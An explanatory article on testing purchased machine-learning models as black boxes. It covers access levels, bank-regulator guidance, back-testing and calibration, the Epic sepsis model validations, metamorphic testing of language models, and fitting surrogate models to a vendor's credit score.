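# Testing a Third-Party Machine-Learning Model as a Black Box

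## What a tester can see of a purchased model

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from data. Its developer collects examples, such as old loan applications with a note of who repaid, and runs a fitting procedure that adjusts many internal numbers, called weights, until the program's outputs match the examples well. Many organisations buy such models instead of building them. Banks buy credit scores and fraud detectors, and firms of all kinds rent language models, which generate text, through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The vendor supplies the model, the buyer is the organisation that uses it, and the tester examines it for the buyer. The tester may be a member of the buyer's staff or an outside firm.

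In black-box testing, the tester examines the model only through its inputs and outputs. The tester chooses an input, sends it to the model and records the output. An input and its output together make one query.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) attributes the growing secrecy about training data and model design to competition among AI companies. The developers of Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek do publish some of these details, and anyone who uses those models can evaluate them independently. For other models, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the developer decides what outsiders can see, and often gives them only an API. A buyer who wants more access has to negotiate for it, preferably before signing the contract.

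### Levels of access

Access to a model is usually divided into three levels. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access as the ability to query a system and observe its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities that a language model computes for its next word, or some of its activations, the intermediate numbers between input and output. White-box access adds the weights, all activations and the ability to train the model further. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for material such as source code, training data and the vendor's own test results, some of which a buyer could obtain without access to the weights.

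Sources don't fully agree on where black-box access ends and grey-box access begins. Some language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Charnock and colleagues count reading that text as black-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* counts it as grey-box. A larger disagreement is over the buyer's own records. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use "grey-box" for an investigator who has the logs, prompts and configuration of a deployed system but not the model's weights. Their typical case is a company that deploys a third-party model, so by their definition nearly every buyer has grey-box access.

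Dehghantanha and Homayoun have a good reason for drawing the line there: they want to reconstruct past incidents, and logs are the evidence. A tester mostly wants to know what the model would do with new inputs. Logs help in choosing those inputs, but they record only past inputs and outputs. Charnock and colleagues' line is therefore more useful for testing, and a buyer with complete logs of its own traffic still has only black-box access to the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also treat their levels as idealised, because real access is often partial. A tester might have weights without training data, or logs without the prompts that were in use at the time.

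### An invented lender

An invented example illustrates the remaining terms. A lender buys a default-risk model from a vendor. The model's six inputs are an applicant's income, debt ratio, age of credit file, number of recent credit applications, employment type and postcode. It returns a number between 0 and 1, which the vendor describes as the probability that the applicant will default. The lender does not know the formula or the data behind it. The lender can make 10,000 test queries and has 2,000 past loans with known outcomes.

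Those 10,000 queries are the query budget. Price, time or a cap on the rate of requests can set such a limit. Trying every combination of just five values for each of the six inputs would take 5⁶ = 15,625 queries, which is more than the budget allows. Scoring the 2,000 past loans once uses a fifth of it.

The operating distribution is the mix of inputs the model receives in the buyer's actual use. For the lender, that means next year's applicants. This mix may differ from the population on which the vendor built the score. It also differs from the 2,000 past loans, because the lender has repayment records only for people it lent to. A model's error rate depends on the distribution on which it is measured. If the score ranks salaried applicants well and self-employed applicants badly, for example, its overall error rate depends on how many of each apply.

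A failure mode is a describable set of inputs on which the output breaks a stated requirement. Suppose the lender requires that, other things equal, a higher debt ratio never lowers the predicted risk. If the score breaks this rule for applicants whose credit file is less than a year old, the lender has found a failure mode and can send those applications to a human underwriter. A single odd score gives the lender much less to act on. To call an output wrong, a tester also needs an oracle, a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones, and good oracles are hard to find for many models.

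### What comes back from a query

Vendors return different kinds of output, and the kind matters nearly as much as the number of queries. The least informative is a bare label, such as "approve" or "decline". An applicant who barely passes and one who passes easily receive the same label, so the tester can locate the boundary only by changing an input until the label flips. If the label flips only once along an input's range, ten queries can locate the flip to within about a thousandth of the range by repeated halving. The result applies only to that input, with the other five held at the values used in the test.

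A tester learns far more from a score than from a label. In an invented example, raising the debt ratio from 0.30 to 0.35 moves the score from 0.020 to 0.026, an effect that a label would not show. Reading the score does not count as grey-box access, because the score is the product the lender bought.

Probabilities are awkward to compare directly, because they squeeze together near 0 and 1. Testers therefore often convert a probability *p* into log-odds:

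log-odds(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and a probability of 0.02 has log-odds of about −3.9. The effects of separate inputs can be added on this scale. An input change that adds 0.7 to the log-odds roughly doubles the odds, which raises an applicant at 2% to about 3.9% and an applicant at 50% to about 67%. The two increases look very different in raw probabilities, but a model that adds up its inputs on the log-odds scale would produce both from the same term.

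Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step they compute a probability for every possible next token given the text so far. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) explains that vendors supply these probabilities as "logprobs", *l*(*t*) = log Pr(*t*), which the tester converts back to probabilities with e^*l*(*t*). At the time, OpenAI and DeepSeek exposed logprobs for only the 20 most likely tokens, so testers could not see the rest of the distribution.

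*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports sending a one-character prompt to all 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many vendors' models. Of these, 710 responded properly, and 164 of those (23%) also returned token log probabilities (logprobs) when asked. Fireworks AI and Azure returned 5 per token, xAI returned 8, and the other providers returned 20. The count is a snapshot, and the number of reachable endpoints varied with rate limits, but it suggests that a tester should not plan on having token probabilities.

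Where the vendor returns only free text, the tester can estimate a probability by asking the same thing many times. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) states the estimate formally. Send the same opening text *x* to the model *N* times and count how often the continuation *y* appears:

P(*y* | *x*) ≈ (number of samples equal to *y*) / *N*

The experiment used OLMo-7B, an open model whose true probabilities the researchers could look up, with up to 16 samples for each opening. The estimated and true probabilities ranked the continuations in much the same order, which was all the method needed. Estimating the probability itself takes more samples. The standard error of the estimate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), which is 0.125 for *p* = 0.5 and 16 samples. Reducing it to 0.01 takes 2,500 samples, a quarter of a 10,000-sample budget, for one probability at one input.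 Rare outputs are even harder to measure, since an answer that the model gives 1% of the time will be missing from 16 samples about 85% of the time. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) criticizes repeated sampling more generally as less efficient than reading the probabilities from a single pass.

Testers also need to repeat queries because the same input, sent twice, may produce two different outputs. Language models commonly draw each token at random according to its probability, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun list further causes, including changing document stores, hidden routing between models and vendor updates. Before attributing a change in output to a change in input, a tester needs to know how much the output varies when the input stays the same. A conventional credit score should return the same number every time, and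 a tester can check this with a few dozen repeated queries.

### Validation, benchmarking and audit

Validation, the examination of a model for a particular use, is one of three activities with similar names, and a buyer who pays for one may believe it has bought another. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), American bank regulators describe validation as an evaluation of whether a model performs as expected, including its reliability and limitations. They add that a similar model may pose different risks at two different banks, and that even a sound model with accurate outputs carries high risk if a bank misapplies it. A vendor's certificate therefore cannot replace the buyer's own validation. For example, the vendor may have tested a credit score thoroughly on salaried borrowers in large cities, while the lender buying it serves farmers.

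Benchmarking compares a model with another model or a fixed set of test cases. It can show that the vendor's score beats the lender's old one, but both may be unfit for the farmers. The American guidance describes benchmarking as one validation tool, which is practical when a bank cannot easily evaluate a model's theoretical construction.

A compliance audit examines the organisation, checking whether the lender has adequate rules for managing its models and whether staff follow them. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies make the same distinction between internal audit and validation, and expect auditors generally not to repeat the validators' work. A lender can pass such an audit with a poor model if it followed a sensible procedure and recorded the result. AI researchers use "audit" more loosely, and much of what they call auditing is testing of the model itself, including the black-box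 work that *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* describes.

### What bank regulators expect of the buyer

Banking has the most developed official guidance on purchased models. In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued revised guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's version, SR 26-2, replaces SR 11-7, the letter that had set the standard since 2011.

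Its section on vendor products acknowledges that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology that it would have for its own model, because parts of the product may be proprietary. The agencies hold that the principles of model risk management still apply. They describe it as sound practice for a bank to understand the vendor model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance, to monitor the model while in use, and to compare its outputs with real outcomes. This advice is partly at odds with the acknowledgement, since a bank can hardly study development data that the vendor withholds. A bank with black-box access can fully carry out only the monitoring and the comparison with outcomes.

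The guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", and supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it. According to a footnote, however, they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

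The agencies also exclude generative AI models, which produce content such as text, and agentic AI systems, which take actions on their own. The guidance therefore covers the invented default score but not a rented language model that summarises loan files. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, explained that these systems were excluded because they are new and changing rapidly, and announced that the agencies would ask for information about banks' use of them.

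The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners titled "Super Intelligence". According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the new framework applies more to generative and agentic systems, and the April guidance covers the other models. The framework creates no new requirements either. Perhaps the most relevant part for buyers is a warning, highlighted in National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, that a vendor may modify an underlying model or add AI functions to an existing product without changing the contract.

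The Reserve Bank of India's (RBI) final guidance on model risk, issued on 3 December 2026, goes further in naming the tests that a buyer may use. According to *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards* (Kumari, 2026), banks and other lenders that cannot see into a third-party model may validate it in other ways, including testing its outputs against predefined benchmarks, back-testing it, and assessing how stable and robust its outputs are. The invented lender could do all of this with the access it has. It could compare the vendor's score with its old one on the same applicants, check the scores of the 2,000 past loans against how those loans turned out, and resubmit applications unchanged or with very small changes to see how far the score moves.

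In its June 2026 draft, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026*, the RBI called on lenders to validate every third-party model independently, whatever certification the vendor supplied, and to secure by contract enough technical documentation to do so. If a vendor disclosed too little about an AI model, the lender was to reduce the risk, for example by limiting the model's use. The RBI also asked that similar inputs to an AI model not produce "excessive or unexplained variation", which a tester can check with queries alone.

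The RBI's final version relaxed the information requirements but left responsibility with the lender. Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility* reports that lenders may adjust their contractual and due-diligence requirements when information about a model is unavailable, but must identify and mitigate the resulting risks. A lender that relies on a third-party model "remains accountable for its outcomes". Like its American counterpart, the text is guidance, and it sets no implementation date. Unlike the American agencies, the RBI includes generative and agentic models and adds safeguards for them, such as human oversight and verification of outputs.

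The RBI also declined to prescribe uniform standards for validation, despite suggestions to do so from those it consulted. An Indian lender may therefore rely on black-box tests, but has to work out for itself how many queries are enough and what a clean result would prove.

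## How to decide that an output is wrong

Suppose a lender sends an application to a purchased model that predicts loan defaults, and the model returns 0.04. The lender can't tell from that output alone whether 0.04 is correct. Software testers call a method for deciding whether an output is correct an oracle, and the lack of one the oracle problem.

Errors in ordinary software are often easy to identify because a programmer knows, for example, what a sorting function should return and can check that it does. Organisations buy predictive models because they don't know the answers. No expert can look at a credit application and say whether the correct probability of default is 0.04 or 0.06. If an applicant with a score of 0.04 defaults, the score may still have been right, since about 4 in 100 such applicants should default. Because a single outcome can't settle whether a probability was correct,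 testers can detect errors only across groups of cases.

The usual way to check a language model's outputs is to pay people to label inputs with the correct answers, but Terragni (2026) argues in *From Untestable to Testable* that this rarely works at the scale required. Failures can be rare and can depend on small changes of phrasing, so a tester may need millions of inputs to gain confidence in the model. A question may also have several acceptable answers, and labellers may disagree about which. Public benchmarks come with labels but seldom resemble the buyer's own use.

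Testers have two main ways to decide that an output is wrong. They can compare outputs with what later happened, or check whether the outputs for related inputs are consistent with each other.

### Back-testing on the buyer's own cases

To back-test a model, the tester runs it on past cases whose outcomes are known. Medical researchers call a similar exercise external validation. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) describes its steps, from establishing a high-quality dataset to judging whether the model is useful in practice.

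For the invented lender, the tester first defines default, for example as a payment 90 days late within two years of the loan. The tester then rebuilds each of the 2,000 past applications as it stood on the day the applicant applied, because a credit file pulled today may already contain the default that the model is supposed to predict. The tester sends each rebuilt application to the model and compares the score with the outcome. The tester should also ask the vendor whether these loans were in the training data, because a model usually does better on cases it was trained on.

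The results can be used to assess two separate properties of the model. One is discrimination, the model's ability to rank cases correctly. The standard measure is the C-statistic, which for a yes-or-no outcome equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* defines it using every possible pair of one person who had the outcome and one who did not. The C-statistic is the share of these pairs in which the person who had the outcome was given the higher predicted probability. If 100 of the lender's 2,000 borrowers defaulted, there are 100 × 1,900 = 190,000 such pairs. If the defaulter has the higher predicted probability in 142,500 of them, the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

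Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed rates. Of all the applicants with a score near 0.30, about 30% should default. The crudest check compares averages: if the lender's scores average 0.08, they predict 160 defaults among 2,000 borrowers, and only 100 occurred. A finer check is the calibration plot, which *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* builds by sorting cases into tenths by predicted probability and plotting the average prediction in each tenth against the observed rate. A well-calibrated model gives points close to the diagonal. The same comparison fits in two numbers, an intercept *a* and a slope *b* on the log-odds scale:

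log-odds(actual probability) = *a* + *b* × log-odds(predicted probability)

Perfect calibration means the intercept *a* is 0 and the slope *b* is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high scores too high and low scores too low relative to one another.

A model can rank well and still be badly calibrated. Suppose the vendor's software doubled the odds behind every score, so that an applicant at 5% came out at 9.5%. The order of the applicants and the AUC would stay the same, but the lender would expect nearly twice as many defaults as it got. This does little harm if the lender only uses the score to turn away the riskiest tenth of applicants, but a lot if it sets interest rates from the score. Researchers check calibration far less often than discrimination, according to the systematic reviews that *Calibration* cites. A buyer can often correct the calibration without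 the vendor's help, by estimating *a* and *b* from its own loans and converting each new score with the formula.

Small samples make both measures unreliable. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* illustrates this with a simulation of a model that predicts which covid-19 patients will deteriorate. The simulation assumed that the model was perfectly calibrated and drew 100 random samples of 100 patients, with about 43 deteriorations in each. Many of the resulting calibration curves could still have misled a tester. The lender has more cases, with 200 loans in each tenth, but defaults are rarer than deteriorations were in the simulation. In a tenth where the true default rate is 1%, the lender would see no defaults about 13% of the time. In a tenth where it is 15%, the observed rate would typically be between 10% and 20%.

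Good discrimination and calibration don't establish that a model improves decisions. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) therefore recommends also assessing utility, which is whether the model leads to better decisions on average, taking into account how harmful each kind of mistake is. Hospitals' experience with a purchased sepsis model illustrates why.

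### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American hospital software company, released a proprietary model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every few minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

The best-known independent test is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). It compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with actual outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of those stays. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the AUC at Michigan was 0.63, and the scores were poorly calibrated.

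The hospital's alert threshold was a score of 6, within the range Epic recommended. At that threshold the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 1,709 (67%) of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight people to find one case. The model flagged 183 sepsis patients (7% of all sepsis cases) who had not received antibiotics in time and for whom an alert could have made the most difference.

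In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to how sepsis was defined. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and of Medicare. Two testers can therefore get very different AUCs from the same model without either miscalculating, so a buyer needs to know what the vendor counted as a case.

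The timing of the predictions mattered even more. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the model on 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The AUC was 0.87 when they used every score up to discharge, 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they used only scores from before clinicians had ordered any antibiotics, fluids or relevant tests. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed such an order before the patient met the criteria, and the model's inputs included antibiotics. Much of the model's apparent skill therefore came from data that existed because clinicians already suspected sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage, and it resembles the lender's mistake of pulling a credit file after the default. Part of the drop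 could also come from the small amount of data available early in a stay, which the researchers examined separately.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, can be tuned on each hospital's records, and predicts sepsis under an international consensus definition called Sepsis-3. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that this definition did not exist when the company developed the first version.

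Andrew Wong, who led the 2021 study, also led a test of the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters across four US health systems, all of which had tuned the model first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. This time the vendor's numbers held up, at least for hospitals that had tuned the model.

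Even so, a hospital could not have copied another hospital's alert threshold. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. At the site with the AUC of 0.92, four out of five flagged patients never developed sepsis, because sepsis was so rare there that false alarms outnumbered true ones even at a low false-alarm rate. The study recommends that each hospital validate the model locally. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

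### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A hospital learns within days or weeks whether a patient developed sepsis, but the lender waits two years to learn whether a borrower defaulted by its definition. Its newest complete results therefore describe people who applied at least two years ago and who may have had different interest rates and jobs from today's applicants. The lender could instead count missed payments in the first three months. This is faster but measures something different, since some borrowers who miss an early payment recover and others default without any early sign.

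The lender never observes some outcomes, such as whether a refused applicant would have repaid. If it made the 2,000 loans, with 100 known defaults, and refused another 1,000 applicants, the default rate among all 3,000 applicants could be anything from 3.3%, if every refused applicant would have repaid, to 36.7%, if none would have. More queries to the model can't narrow this range, because they return only scores.

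The gap also distorts results for the borrowers whom the lender did accept. Suppose its old rules refused everyone with a debt ratio above 0.45, and accepted people between 0.35 and 0.45 only if they had a guarantor. The vendor's model has no input for guarantors. In a back-test, borrowers in that band would default less often than predicted, and the model would look too pessimistic. If the lender then lowered the predicted default rates for that band and began lending there without guarantors, it would lose money. One remedy is to approve a small random sample of the applicants whom the rules would refuse and record how many default. The lender has to pay for those defaults, and if 20 of 100 such borrowers default, the estimated default rate still has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

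Wong and colleagues faced a similar problem. Their definition of sepsis required that staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so patients with untreated sepsis were counted as not having it. The model was also already sending alerts, which could prompt the very orders that the definition relied on and make the model look more accurate than it was. The researchers compared sepsis rates before and after the new version went live and found no significant difference, which is somewhat reassuring. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, without alerts, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A lender that has not yet started using a score can easily run a silent test. It can collect scores for several months while deciding by its old rules, and later compare them with repayments that the scores did not influence.

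### Metamorphic relations

The other way to get around the oracle problem doesn't require outcomes. A tester who doesn't know the right output for an input may still know how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes. Tsong Yueh Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed testing software this way in 1998 and named it metamorphic testing. Terragni gives the example of a function that squares numbers. A tester who cannot work out the square of a long number still knows that the number and its negative must have the same square.

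Each such rule is a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define it as a logical implication. For a model *f* and two or more inputs *x*₁, …, *xₙ*:

*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*xₙ*))

*R*ᵢ is a relation between the inputs, and *R*ₒ is the relation that must then hold between the outputs. The tester changes a source input in a way that satisfies *R*ᵢ to make a follow-up input, sends both to the model and checks *R*ₒ. If *R*ₒ fails, at least one of the outputs is wrong, although the tester may not know which.

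The most common relations are invariances, where a change to the input should not affect the output. For example, the lender's score should stay the same if an application lists income as 40,000.00 instead of 40,000. A language model should give the same answer to a question and its paraphrase. Testers also check invariance when they change a personal attribute to look for discrimination or add noise to measure robustness.

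Other relations specify an expected direction, such as the lender's rule that a higher debt ratio should never lower the predicted risk. If *d* is the debt ratio, *R*ᵢ requires that *x*₂ match *x*₁ on the other five inputs and that *d*₂ > *d*₁, and *R*ₒ requires that *f*(*x*₂) ≥ *f*(*x*₁). For example, an applicant with an eight-month-old credit file and a debt ratio of 0.30 might score 0.061. The tester raises only the ratio, to 0.40, and the score falls to 0.052. The pair of scores breaks the rule, even though neither is obviously absurd and the lender doesn't know the applicant's true risk.

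This test also works on refused applicants, since it needs no repayment history. The lender has already used 2,000 queries to score its past loans. Scoring the 1,000 refused applications and then resending all 3,000 with a higher debt ratio takes another 4,000, bringing the total to 6,000 of its 10,000 queries. If most of the violations involve credit files less than a year old, they form a failure mode.

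A third kind of relation requires consistency between separate answers. If a vendor sells both a one-year and a two-year default score, the two-year probability must be at least as high as the one-year probability, because anyone who defaults within one year has also defaulted within two. With language models, the tester can ask several linked questions. In Cho and colleagues' collection, for example, if a first statement implies a second and the second implies a third, the model should not label the first and third as contradictory.

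*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a metamorphic relation as a necessary condition that any correct system must satisfy. This description fits mathematics better than lending. People with no debt may be slightly riskier than people with a little, because some have never shown that they can repay. A model that correctly learned this would break the lender's rule near a debt ratio of zero. Before treating a violation as a fault, the lender should therefore decide whether the rule is a policy, which the model must follow regardless, or a belief about borrowers, which may be mistaken.

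### Metamorphic tests of language models

Cho and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind on language models. They searched 1,024 papers, collected 191 relations for 24 language tasks, and wrote software to apply 36 of those relations. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, all since superseded, on four tasks: answering questions from a passage, judging whether one statement follows from another, rating how positive a text is, and naming the relationship between two people or things in a text. The inputs came from public datasets with known answers. They ran 561,267 tests, each made up of a source input and its follow-ups.

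The relations failed in 18% of tests on average. The rate was 14% for GPT-4 and 21% for Hermes 2, but it varied far more between relations, from almost 0% to 80%. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), the researchers' paper on the software, includes a typical violation. They gave GPT-4o a passage stating that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and asked which geological features glaciers form. The answer is not in the passage, and the model correctly answered "unknown". When the researchers added random spaces to the input, the model answered "cirque".

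The researchers inspected more than 900 violations by hand (the paper gives both 937 and 967) and judged about 60% to be real faults. They had picked three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, which gave rare violations as much weight as common ones, so the share of real faults among all violations could be higher or lower. The false-alarm rate for individual relations and tasks ranged from 0% to 70%.

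The most common cause of false alarms was a change to the input that altered its meaning. Under one relation, a spelling mistake should not affect the answer, but the software changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?", and a person might not understand the resulting question either. Replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review is harmless in many tasks, but it can justifiably raise a rating of how positive the review is.

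Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. Two free-text answers can differ in wording but mean the same thing, so the researchers used a second, smaller language model to score their similarity. This model sometimes failed to match "unknown" with another way of saying that the passage gave no answer. Some questions also have more than one right answer. Charles II, for example, was both the son and the successor of Charles I, and the test counts a switch from one to the other as a failure.

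A tester of the lender's score avoids most of these problems. Raising a debt ratio from 0.30 to 0.40 is unambiguous, and comparing two scores needs no judgement, so false alarms come mainly from mistaken rules. Testing a language model that summarises loan files is harder, and the lender should expect to review many of the reported violations manually.

Randomness adds to that work. The researchers reran 99,099 failed tests nine times each. Only 28% failed in all ten runs, and 62% failed in more than half. They concluded that inconsistency was not a major concern. However, a violation that disappears in half of the runs is weak evidence of a particular fault, so it makes sense for a tester to repeat each one before reporting it to a vendor.

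### Why a model can pass and still be wrong

Because the datasets came with known answers, Cho and colleagues could also measure how many wrong answers the relations missed. In about 27% of tests, the model's answer to the source input was wrong but the relation held. In another 10%, the answer was wrong and the relation failed. The relations therefore flagged only about a quarter of the tests that began with a wrong answer. Some of those answers were correct but marked wrong, because the labels for relationships list only one of several correct ones. But on question answering, where the relations failed least often, they flagged an even smaller share, roughly one in eight. This is probably because a model that misinterprets a question tends to misinterpret its paraphrase in the same way, so the two wrong answers agree.

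In 11% of tests, however, the model answered the source input correctly but still broke a relation. If these were real faults, the model probably got the follow-up input wrong, and that input had no label. Metamorphic tests can therefore find errors that a labelled dataset misses, and they take little extra effort to run alongside one.

A model can satisfy every relation tested between its outputs and still be useless. For example, if a loan-default model returns 0.05 for every applicant, raising the debt ratio never lowers the score, reformatting the income never changes it, and repeated queries always agree. A tester could catch this model by requiring that some changes raise the score by a minimum amount, but the tester would need to know how large the effect should be.

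A back-test would expose the constant score, which would have an AUC of 0.5. It would also expose a model that ranks applicants well but doubles everyone's odds of default, which no comparison between two scores would reveal. But neither method would find the fault if the model doubled the odds only for applicants with a debt ratio above 0.45, all of whom the lender has always refused. Their scores would still rise with debt, so the relation would hold, and the lender would have no repayments from them to compare with the scores.

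## System identification: fitting a stand-in model to inputs and outputs

Back-tests and metamorphic relations check a model against requirements the tester already has in mind. They don't describe the overall behavior of the lender's purchased score, such as how steeply the predicted risk rises with the debt ratio, whether it jumps anywhere, or which inputs alter each other's effects. With that description, the lender could notice faults it hadn't thought to test for.

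Control engineers have used system identification since the late 1950s to predict how a machine will respond to its controls, because working out the physics can be too expensive. They send the machine a series of inputs, record the outputs and fit a mathematical model to the records. A tester can do the same with a vendor's model. The result is a surrogate model, a simpler model that describes how the vendor's model behaves.

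### The four parts of an identification

*Nonlinear System Identification* (Schoukens and Ljung, 2019) divides system identification into four parts: the data, a set of candidate models, a criterion for choosing among them, and validation. One example uses a recording of the hydraulic pressure (the input) and tip position (the output) of a crane that lifts logs. The engineers fitted linear models to the first half of the recording and validated the best one on the second half, where its fit was 42% (100% is perfect). They then widened the set of candidates by applying a nonlinear function to the pressure before it entered the linear model, and the fit rose to 72%. The fitted function flattened at its ends, which suggests that beyond a certain point extra pressure has little effect on the crane.

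The usual criterion is least squares. For *N* records, it selects the coefficients θ that minimise the sum of squared errors:

θ̂ = argmin over θ of Σₜ (*y*(*t*) − *ŷ*(*t* | θ))², for *t* = 1, …, *N*

Here *y*(*t*) is the recorded output and *ŷ*(*t* | θ) is the candidate model's output with coefficients θ. Because the errors are squared, one error of 2 counts as much as a hundred errors of 0.2.

### Inputs that bring out the behaviour

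A fitted model can describe only behaviour that appears in the data. If all the lender's test applications came from salaried applicants, no fitting method could recover how the score treats the self-employed. Engineers call the inputs they apply to a system its excitation. Schoukens and Ljung advise choosing one that covers the intended use and brings out every feature of interest. This is easier for the lender than for an engineer, who may damage a machine by driving it too hard, because the lender needs only one query to test an invented application with a debt ratio of 0.9.

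Schoukens and Ljung describe a vehicle clutch that was first tested with the wrong input signals. A short, strong pulse of current fills the clutch with oil, and a weak current then engages it smoothly. Models fitted to random, noise-like signals failed completely on these pulses and became unstable. The engineers therefore designed a new test signal that combined a pulse with small random variations.

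The clutch models failed because they had to extrapolate. A few points determine a straight line everywhere, but a curved surface can take any shape outside the region the tester has sampled. Schoukens and Ljung write that extrapolation of a nonlinear model "should be avoided at all cost" unless physical knowledge determines the shape of the surface. Someone testing a credit-scoring model has no such knowledge to rely on.

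*Cracking black-box models* shows the same danger with machine-learning models. It compares models of several types, such as decision trees and neural networks, trained on the same data. The models gave similar answers where training examples were plentiful, but where examples were sparse, their answers depended heavily on the type of model. A surrogate that matches the vendor's score on typical applicants may therefore be wrong about unusual ones.

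A fitted model can be extrapolating even when each input lies within its tested range. In another of Schoukens and Ljung's examples, two signals sent to an oscillator had almost the same peak and the same mix of frequencies, but one drove the oscillator into states that the fitting data had never reached. The fitted model's errors were much larger there. Similarly, the lender's data may include debt ratios of 0.5 and credit files six months old, but no applicant with both.

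### Errors that more data cannot remove

Structural error is the error that remains because the surrogate's form cannot express what the system does. Schoukens and Ljung demonstrate it by fitting a straight line, *y* = *au*, to noise-free data from the curve *y* = arctan(*u*). The best slope depends on the inputs. It is 0.95 for inputs spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and 0.53 for inputs spread evenly between −3 and 3. A tester who used the steeper line at *u* = 3 would predict 2.86, although the true value is 1.25. More points from the same range would not help, because no straight line can match the curve.

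A conventional credit score has no noise either, so apart from rounding, whatever a well-fitted surrogate gets wrong about it is structural error.

Structural error also makes the margins of error that statistical software prints next to each coefficient unreliable. The standard formulas assume that the errors are unrelated to the inputs, which is false when the surrogate has the wrong shape. Schoukens and Ljung report that in a wind-tunnel test of an aircraft wing, the true variation was about three times what the formula gave. They recommend repeating the experiment with different inputs and seeing how much the results vary. The lender could fit its surrogate to several separate batches of queries and compare the coefficients.

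*An Iterative Bayesian Approach for System Identification based on Linear Gaussian Models* (Tzikas and Kochenderfer, 2025) describes a method that applies to any black box *y* = *g*(*x*). The method fits a model to the records so far, picks the next input that should most reduce the uncertainty about the coefficients, records the output and fits again. According to the paper, if the model's error stops shrinking from round to round, the chosen family of models is probably unsuitable.

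### Fitting a surrogate to the lender's score

The tester can reuse the lender's 6,000 queries from the back-test and the debt-ratio test, and add others to fill gaps. The tester first converts each score to log-odds, *y*. Rounding makes *y* imprecise for very low scores. A score reported as 0.001 could be anything from 0.0005 to 0.0015, a range of 1.1 in log-odds, so the tester should ask the vendor for more decimal places.

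The simplest useful surrogate adds up a separate contribution from each input:

*ŷ* = β₀ + *g*₁(income) + *g*₂(debt ratio) + *g*₃(file age) + *g*₄(recent applications) + *g*₅(employment type) + *g*₆(postcode)

For the four numerical inputs, *g* is a curve, typically a spline, which joins short polynomial pieces smoothly. For employment type and postcode area, *g* is a list with one number per category. The tester can fit all six functions in one step by ordinary least-squares linear regression, then plot the six contributions side by side to see, for example, how the predicted risk changes with income.

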